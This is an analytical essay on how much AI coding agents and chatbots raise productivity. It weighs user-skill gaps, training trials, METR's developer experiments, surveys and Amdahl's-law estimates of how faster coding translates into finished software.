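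So some people are better than others at using the same model on the same questions. It is less clear how far this carries over to programming, because these were exam questions, the models are old, and nobody measured hours. Someone who is good at questioning a chatbot about physics may not be good at directing a programming agent for an afternoon.

### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

The best-known figure for the user gap comes from OpenAI's usage records. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) compares a "typical user", at the median, with a "power user", at the 95th percentile. Both subscribe to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, so they have access to the same reasoning models and tools. OpenAI measured how many reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working through a problem) each used and called the result "thinking capabilities".

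The power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user and almost three times as many per message, which suggests that the power user also sent somewhat over twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times the typical user's total reasoning tokens.

Across more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay for it there may be unusually intensive users. The ranking may therefore depend more on who subscribes than on how well a country uses AI.

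George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, went further than the data allow when he wrote in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that these differences "already translate into real productivity gains". The main support for this claim is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would both use more features and save more time, even if the features made no difference.

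In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the German technology site heise online objected that nobody can derive a productivity gain from these figures, let alone show that heavier use caused one. It also pointed out that OpenAI would benefit from the heavier use it recommends. OpenAI presents it as a problem that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users have never tried data analysis, but some of them may have no data to analyse.

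The objection is right. Reasoning tokens measure consumption, and a sevenfold gap can arise without any difference in skill. Someone who asks similar questions on 21 days a month uses seven times as many tokens as someone who asks them on three. Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so an engineer will use more than an estate agent who wants letters edited. Skill can also lower the count, since a programmer who tells the agent which file contains the date bug saves it a long search. Reported token counts for coding scaffolds with similar pass rates have differed fortyfold.

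OpenAI says its figure understates the overhang because it leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and people who reach the models through other software. That is probably true of token consumption. But the figure doesn't measure how much more work the typical user would finish with seven times the tokens, which could be anything from a great deal to nothing. A strict halt would also fix the computing per task, so the typical user couldn't close the part of the gap that comes from longer reasoning on each request.

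### Success rates among Claude's users

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides evidence closer to output. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

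Claude also rated whether the session succeeded. A "verified success" also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matches the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
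| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Session hit trouble, then reached verified success | 4% | 15% for experts |
| Session hit trouble, then the user gave up with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Novices do much worse, but most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users. If a typical user is already intermediate, becoming an expert would add at most about 5 points of verified success.

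Even the novices' disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert, particularly if Claude had to keep correcting them. Experienced people are also more likely to run tests and save their changes, which counts as evidence of success. On the looser measure of partial success, the gap is about 15 points on a base of 77, which is proportionally much smaller than the doubling in verified success.

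Expertise here also means knowing the subject of the task, which a course in prompting wouldn't teach. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, so training as a programmer mattered surprisingly little. A firm might quickly close part of the expertise gap by giving the agent to whoever knows the problem best, since teaching the problem to someone else could take years.

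*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reached a different conclusion about which skill matters. In a randomised experiment, participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model helped on average, but the gains varied widely. Skill at getting, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The participants were studying the subject for the experiment, so perhaps few knew enough beforehand for prior knowledge to matter. The experiment randomised access to AI, not skill in using it, so the link between skill and gains is a correlation.

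*Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), looked at experience with AI itself. It sampled a million conversations from February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The older accounts had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, again in Claude's judgement. Part of this difference came from what people asked for, since it fell to about 3 points among users making the same narrow kind of request. It was about 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the country and the type of use.

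This adjustment estimates the effect of task choice, which accounted for about two fifths of the raw difference in one comparison and, together with the other factors, about a fifth in the fuller one. The remaining 3 or 4 points do not necessarily come from learning. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude within six months, leaving the satisfied ones in the sample, and early adopters may have been more capable from the start. Even if experience causes the whole difference, its effect is modest, much smaller than a sevenfold gap in tokens might suggest.

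### What happens when people are trained

Randomly assigning people to training removes most of these doubts. It makes the trained and untrained groups alike on average, so a later difference between them should come from the training. Trials that compare work with and without AI instead measure the whole effect of having the tool.

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, had 164 law students take an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, a second could use a language model if they wished, and a third had the same option plus about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. The trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group with access, about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not raise scores.

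That is a good result for ten minutes of training. But when Chen and Bao divided the effect into wider use and better use, most of it seemed to come from wider use, though the estimates are imprecise. If so, the training mainly closed an adoption gap by persuading more students to use the tool, and it did little for those who would have used it anyway.

The largest of these trials also had the most practical measure of output. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the national total, to three groups. They gave 1,197 judges access to JudgeGPT, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and six evening lectures on using it in court work. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

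Judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT four times as much as those who had the tool but took the general course. They made more requests to improve or summarise text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. In the court records, a district with the median share of judges in the targeted group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals fell slightly, so the judges don't seem to have sped up by deciding carelessly.

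The 6.3% combines the effects of the tool and the training. The court records give totals for whole districts, and Mehmood and colleagues estimated the effect from how many of a district's judges had received both. Comparing the two groups with JudgeGPT isolates the effect of training, but the trial gives no separate figure for cases resolved in that comparison, only a large difference in use.

A trial at the clothing retailer Gap, reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. The 388 employees who took part had the same access to Microsoft Copilot, but half got standard training in its features and half learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and refine its answers over several rounds. On a writing task marked out of 20, the first group averaged 17.3 and the second 18.1, a difference that chance could easily explain.

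Of the documents handed in, 77% of the second group's got full marks, compared with 62% of the first group's. Farach and colleagues chose that comparison after finding that 68% of all documents had full marks, which left little room for the average score to rise. More than half of the second group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the first, and the two groups worked at different times of day. The trial is weak evidence for a useful effect, though it doesn't rule one out.

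The same employees also worked in pairs on a plan for adopting AI. Some pairs had to meet online, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write the draft from the transcript. These pairs scored 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who worked however they liked scored 15.6. The pairs who had to meet online were also far more likely to finish without a document, partly because many could not connect with each other. The grading model gave longer documents higher scores, but adjusting for length removed only a third of the difference. Telling people how to work with AI can easily produce worse results than letting them work as they normally would.

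The biggest effects on output come from teaching firms where to use AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the firms received technical training and credits for the models. The treated firms also studied how other companies had reorganised production around AI, while the rest attended general entrepreneurship workshops. The treated firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest.

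The revenue figure is weak evidence about established firms. The gains were largest among the top tenth of the startups, and one startup went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks. The 12% rise in tasks is a better guide, although it doesn't show how much each task was worth. Part of that rise also belongs to the workflow gap rather than the user gap, because some of these firms rebuilt whole processes.

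### How widely people have handed work over

The user gap exists only where people already use AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a representative July survey of 1,106 employed American adults, covering ten common tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. One in five workers said that AI now handled at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor.

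A person counts towards that fifth after handing AI a single task, however small. In most cases AI did only part of a task. Even among people who design software, only 10% said AI did all or nearly all of their design work.

Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all. Roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. People probably hand over the most work where AI already does well, as Epoch AI notes, so handing over more of the other tasks might save less time, or even make them take longer.

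### The user gap in hours

An example shows how much these doubts affect the estimate. Suppose a typical user and an expert at the same firm each do work that would take 40 hours a week without AI. With the same model and product, the typical user finishes in 38 hours and the expert in 34. These numbers are invented, but saving two hours is not unusual. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about a third of people who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks.

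If models stopped improving but the typical user learned to do everything the expert does, she would finish her week's work in 34 hours instead of 38. Her output per hour would rise by 11.8% (38/34 − 1).

If half of the four-hour difference exists because the expert's job contains more work that suits AI, the typical user could save only two more hours, and her gain would be 38/36 − 1, or 5.6%. If training closed only half of that two-hour gap, her gain would be 2.7%. The firm as a whole gains even less, because its existing experts have nothing to catch up on. The last column assumes a team of eight typical users and two experts.

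| Assumption | Typical user's hours | Her gain in output per hour | Team's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She matches the expert completely | 34 | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Half the difference comes from the expert's tasks | 36 | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Training also closes only half of the rest | 37 | 2.7% | 2.2% |

When Anthropic compared old and new accounts' success in chat conversations, adjusting for the task removed about two fifths of the difference. The assumption of one half removes more, but the share could be quite different for hours saved at work.

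Removing all of the difference due to tasks could also go too far. The adjustment should remove only the part that comes with the job, which the typical user can't change. If she spends her week on the phone to suppliers, she can't copy a colleague who writes reports. But some of the difference comes from knowing which parts of one's own job to hand over, which people can learn. The Pakistani judges' course moved them towards tasks that suited the tool, and the startups gained from finding new places to use theirs.

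### A trial with the model held fixed

To find out how much of the gap people could close, a large employer would have to assign training at random while everyone kept the same model, scaffold and usage limits. This would be easier if models really stopped improving, because no new release would arrive halfway through. Both groups should take a course of the same length, with one learning to use the agent on its own work and the other learning about AI in general. Assigning whole teams would be best, since colleagues share tricks.

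The outcome should be finished work per hour, counting any hours people later spend repairing it. Reviewers should not know which training each person had, and the analysis has to include people who drop out or submit nothing.

Everyone should also get some of their work at random from a common pool of tasks on which they must use the agent. If the trained group did better only on its ordinary work, the training probably changed how often people used AI or what they used it for. If the group also did better on the common tasks, its members had become better at directing the agent. Giving the same tasks to the firm's best users would show how far behind them the trained group still was.

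Such a trial would need many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of output between people and δ is the effect. If σ is 30% of average output, detecting the 5.6% gain in the example takes about 450 people per group, and detecting the 2.7% gain takes about 1,900. Assigning whole teams raises these numbers, while measuring everyone's output beforehand lowers them.

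A trial of about that size was due to run between May and October 2026. Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered an experiment with about 10,000 employees of a large European bank. Its investigators include staff from the bank BBVA and from OpenAI. Employees are split into four equal groups, which receive training, emails encouraging them to use AI, both, or neither. But the primary outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, and the only evidence on time saved comes from a voluntary survey. The bank could learn much more from the same experiment by comparing how much work each group completed.

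## Measuring the time coding agents save developers

To estimate how much more developers could gain from a model that has stopped improving, we first need to know how much time they already save. Asking developers is easy, but their answers are unreliable. Randomised trials are more reliable, but the most informative kind has become hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

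### How a task-level trial works

Suppose a programmer at the web shop has 20 jobs on her list. For each one, she writes down how long she expects it to take with AI and without. A coin flip then decides, job by job, whether she may use AI. She does all 20 and records her hours. The coin spreads hard jobs about evenly between the two groups, and her forecasts let a researcher correct for any imbalance that remains. The result is a percentage change in time:

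S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

An S of −20% means that jobs take 20% less time, which raises output per hour by 25% (1 / 0.8 − 1).

The developer needs to list her jobs before flipping the coin, because otherwise AI can raise the number of jobs she finishes without any more work getting done, for instance if she splits one change into three. But a fixed list leaves out the jobs she would attempt only with AI. The method works best when she does one job at a time, and it captures differences in quality only if somebody grades the results. Like any comparison of work with and without AI, it also leaves out what she could gain by using AI better.

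### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. On tasks where they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

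Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers a cut of 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the hours they later recorded, but they misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. One possible reason is that AI made the work feel easier, as some of them said. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

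The models are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown doesn't show how agents affect developers in December 2026, but it is still relevant to frozen models. The developers were free to work without AI, but judging by the recordings, they used it on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been the last model ever released, they could have recovered the lost time on such tasks by no longer using it, but they would first have had to notice that it was slowing them down.

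It is less clear whether better use of the tools could have turned the slowdown into a saving. Becker and colleagues list poor elicitation among the factors with an uncertain effect, since the developers used few tokens and didn't try some techniques. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of such a change but left out tests or documentation, or broke style rules. A scaffold could have enforced these requirements. But practice with Cursor didn't seem to help. Developers who already knew it slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

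### How the second trial lost its comparison

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
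|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear saving. The change since the first trial is slightly clearer. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82. If the two estimates are independent and both intervals are 95% intervals, the 95% interval for that fall is roughly 5% to 50%. The ten developers who returned may have differed from the six who didn't, though.

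METR thinks its late-2025 figures are a bad proxy for the real effect. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some didn't finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

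A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the jobs where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time on four of them, but she keeps those out of the trial. The trial therefore measures only the 5% that AI saves on the other six. Over all ten jobs, AI would cut her time from 20 hours to 15.4, a saving of 23%.

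Running several agents at once also made time hard to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one job and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. If she logs the same hour against both, the trial counts two hours of work when she spent only one.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to estimate the size of the selection problem from METR's published data. AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the other tasks, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. These assumptions favour a large effect, but the true saving could still be higher than 20%, because nobody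 knows what the missing tasks were like and AI would have saved 90% of the time on that 20-hour job.

### Other trials and their measures

Earlier experiments mostly found gains. Becker and colleagues cite one by Peng and colleagues in which developers using GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, built a simple web server 56% faster. The exercise was short and resembled a lot of the model's training data. Another experiment, by Paradis and colleagues, found a 21% speedup on an assigned task.

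The largest experiments took place inside companies. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. An analysis by company found that weekly pull requests (sets of changes a developer submits for review) rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Developers who were newer to their company gained more, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). That fits METR's first result, since the developers METR studied knew their projects extremely well and had little to learn from a model.

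The company experiments counted output instead of timing a fixed list of jobs. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI took longer to finish their tasks but wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work. A researcher who counted lines would have reported a large gain.

Studies that measure the effect of agents by counting code have the same weakness, and their results disagree. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting software projects. Developers made 109% more commits (saved sets of changes) 21 to 30 weeks after adopting agents that work alongside them than similar developers had made a year earlier. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that adopting agents raised commits by only 20%.

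Part of the difference comes from how each study averaged its results. Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone in a firm, including people who barely used the agent. Demirer and colleagues averaged each adopter's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Among the most active quarter of developers, the rise was 62%. People also tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who took up Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits months later, so some of the increase among AI adopters may not be due to AI. Neither study measured hours, and more commits don't necessarily mean more finished software.

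Workplace trials can still show no benefit from coding agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026) reported on a two-day trial in which robotics developers at a company worked with and without an agent. The agent didn't help them complete more tasks, finish sooner or produce better-functioning solutions. It did worst on the tasks that most resembled the clean ones the researchers had tested it on before. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor. On the second day, the solutions made with the agent partly caught up with those made without it in code quality and readability, but mostly not in how well they worked. The trial was too short to tell whether more practice would have closed the remaining gap.

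Results also vary because researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature on AI coding assistants, and found that a study typically uses five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### Three times the speed for less than twice the value

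METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

These answers can both be right, because people change what they do when some of their tasks take less time. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. If AI halves the time a pull request takes and she still splits her day equally, she finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

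Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so by that measure she is 33% more productive. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the gain 50%. The gain in value is between the two, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41%.

The range widens as the speedup grows. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives 67% on the old work, 200% on the new work and 124% in value. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value job that somebody does only because AI has made it quick. At the web shop, it might be an elaborate dashboard of download errors that nobody looks at more than once.

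METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using a model to estimate how long each job would have taken by hand. The implied time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold per person. But when one staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests, about half of the estimated hours were for work they wouldn't have done without AI. The model also tended to overestimate the time a person would need. METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity.

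The same problem affects a much-discussed figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this.

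Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what METR measured, reported the smallest gains of any group.

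Respondents also estimated their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial measured a slowdown with the tools of that period. The people and the question were different, but the discrepancy is another reason to doubt the size of the gains respondents reported.

The trend in reported gains may be more reliable than their size, because if people exaggerate by the same proportion each year, the exaggeration cancels out. The reported gain in value rose from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, a factor of about 1.5. In METR's trials, the returning developers' speed with AI relative to without it improved by a factor of 1.45 (1.19 / 0.82) over a similar period. The intervals are wide, though, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

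### Better models or better practice

The cause of this improvement matters more than its size for predicting what would happen if models stopped improving. Between early 2025 and early 2026, developers got stronger models, moved from chat and editor tools towards agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and learned how to use them. A halt in model progress would stop only the first of these changes.

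Demirer and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of better models from the effect of developers learning to use the tools. They followed developers who adopted a tool in the first three weeks after its release through the year. Copilot's autocomplete ran on an essentially unchanged model for the second half of 2022, and after an initial burst of activity, its early adopters' gain in commits did not grow. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain fell and then steadied while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. They conclude that the growing gains came mainly from better models, with little from developers learning over time.

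This is good evidence that new models mattered, but weaker evidence that practice didn't matter. Developers have little to learn about accepting an autocomplete suggestion, whereas directing an agent involves many choices. The data also cover only about five weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared, and Claude Code kept changing throughout.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot from November 2026 that better isolates the model's effect. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved after eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Since working practices were equally developed for both groups, the difference should come from the model. But this was a single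 task with an easily measured goal, which suits agents well, so the gain on the web shop's mixed list of jobs would probably be smaller.

Tests of scaffolds on fixed models suggest the same thing, since a year of work on Claude Code made almost no difference. As for how people use agents, the METR employee with by far the largest time savings in the transcripts also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two, while the others mostly ran one. This is only a correlation, and the extra jobs may have been less valuable, but a trial that has people do one job at a time would miss any gain from running several agents at once.

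Most of the improvement since early 2025 therefore probably came from better models, though the exact share is a guess. If scaffolds and practice contributed a quarter of the 1.45-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale, they alone made developers about 10% faster. If they contributed half, the figure is about 20%.

Even a perfect split between the gains from better models and the gains from better habits would be hard to use to predict what happens after models stop improving, because which habits work well depends on the model. Running three agents unattended made little sense when each needed constant correction. Some of what looks like a gain from Opus 4.5 came from habits that only became worthwhile with it. If models stopped improving, developers could keep finding habits that suit the last model, perhaps for a year or two, but no stronger model would make further habits worthwhile.

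Epoch AI applied METR's transcript method to changes in Codex's public code. It found that on a small but growing share of their days, contributors produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The contributors were getting newer models and a newer scaffold during this period, so the growth could be due to either or both.

### Following one model over time

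None of these studies measures how much time developers save with an agent whose model stays the same while everything around it improves. The autocomplete cohort study kept the same model, but it lasted only about half a year, covered a much simpler tool and counted commits rather than time saved.

A suitable trial could build on METR's pilot and on a proposal in *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It suggests writing about 50 new tasks every few months and timing people who work on them with different models, at roughly $10,000 for each new model. The important addition would be to keep an old model in every round:

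1. Choose a model with public weights, so that no company can withdraw or alter it, and save a copy of the scaffold that people use with it.
2. Write a large pool of tasks at the start and divide it at random among the rounds, so that later rounds aren't harder or easier on average.
3. Every three months, randomly give developers one of three setups: the frozen model in the saved scaffold, the frozen model in the best current scaffold, or the newest model in that same current scaffold.
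4. Record the hours of human attention each set of tasks needs to reach a fixed standard. Let people run several agents at once, and use reviewers who don't know which setup produced the work.

If people with the first setup get faster from round to round, their practice has improved. The difference between the first two setups in the same round is the gain from scaffolds, and the difference between the last two is the gain from the model. Nobody has to work without AI, so fewer developers should refuse, though some may still dislike spending a day with an old model.

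One source of error would remain. Between rounds, the developers would use newer models at work and bring habits formed with them back to the frozen model, whereas in a real halt they would have only the old model to learn from. Some of those habits would help, and others, such as trusting the agent with too much, would slow them down.

Judging by the noise in METR's first trial, a new trial would need about 1,100 tasks of similar length to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in time between two setups. At two hours a task, the developers' pay would be $110,000 at METR's lower rate and $330,000 at its higher one. Detecting a 10% change from one round to the next with the same setup would take about another 1,100 tasks, split between the two rounds.

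## From faster coding to more finished software

When a coding agent saves a programmer an hour, her team may release less than an hour's worth of extra software, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and deal with whatever breaks. How much of the saved time turns into finished work depends on how much of the job was coding and whether faster coding slows down the other parts.

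### Amdahl's law at the web shop

Suppose a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes 1 − s days for the unchanged part and s/k days for the faster part. Output is the inverse of the time per job, so it rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, where it gives the speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

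Suppose coding is 30% of the web shop's work, review is 15%, and everything else, such as planning, meetings and support, is 55%. If an agent triples coding speed, coding takes 10% of the original total time and the whole job takes 80%, so the shop produces 1.25 times as much. Even an agent that wrote code instantly would only raise output to 1.43 times the original level.

Faster coding can also add review work. If the agent's changes are long, or the programmer submits them without reading them, review might take twice as long per job. The total is 10 + 30 + 55 = 95% of the original time, and output rises only 1.05 times. If better checks instead halve the original review time, the total is 72.5% and output rises 1.38 times. A team in the first situation could therefore produce 31% more (1.38 / 1.05) with the same model and coding speed by improving its checks.

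The law assumes that people spend the hours they save on more jobs of the same kind, and that they can move freely between writing and reviewing. If only two people may approve changes to the payment code, hours saved by everyone else won't get those changes approved sooner.

### How much of the week is coding

In *Time Warp* (2025), Microsoft developers reported spending only about 11% of their working week on coding, compared with 12% on meetings and communication, 9% on debugging and 5% on code review. With these shares, the same changes have a much smaller effect.

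| Change | Output with 30% coding, 15% review | Output with 11% coding, 5% review |
|---|---|---|
| Coding three times as fast | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| The same, and review takes twice as long | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| The same, and review takes half as long | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Coding takes no time, review unchanged | 1.43 | 1.12 |

Other surveys give larger shares. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares several such sources, estimates range from 11% to over 60%, mostly because surveys define coding differently. The time spent on code review is just as uncertain. Ten employees of one company, interviewed for *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), averaged four hours a week on it, about 10% of a 40-hour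 week.

How coding is defined matters more than the agent's exact speed. If agents tripled the speed of writing, debugging and testing code for the 21 developers, their output would rise to 1.55 times its current level, more than if writing code alone became instant. A speedup measured only on writing code applies only to the hours spent on that. Applying it to the 60% figure would greatly exaggerate the gain, unless agents speed up debugging and the other work it includes by as much.

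### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready

Amdahl's law also assumes the agent's code is equivalent to the code it replaces. METR tested this assumption in 2025 on 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in its first developer trial. In METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone in a simple scaffold, passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. Staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that a maintainer could merge (accept into the project's main code) as is.

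Four of the 15 solutions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four and 42 minutes across all 15, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers took. So the agent saved some work even where its solution was unusable, but these are rough guesses that exclude the time a developer spends writing the prompt and finding the faults.

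In a follow-up with better judges, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 changes by five models, along with human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without telling them which changes came from AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

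These agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompts and elicitation could fix many of the problems, though this is less plausible for changes that break something else. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate has probably fallen since. In a later experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, METR judged about 70% of the best models' improvements good enough to merge, but that task is very different.

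### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on what happens when a whole organisation codes faster comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026). The study followed a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

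The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the announcement came out.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose about 12% when a developer started, and the gain grew as they used the tools more, reaching 46% by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users, so it could have come from AI reviewers, better models in tools the study didn't track, or something unrelated to AI.

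He and colleagues conclude that AI's effect lies between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. The true effect could be below 1.5 times. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They may be right, but by 2026 too few people worked without AI to test this.

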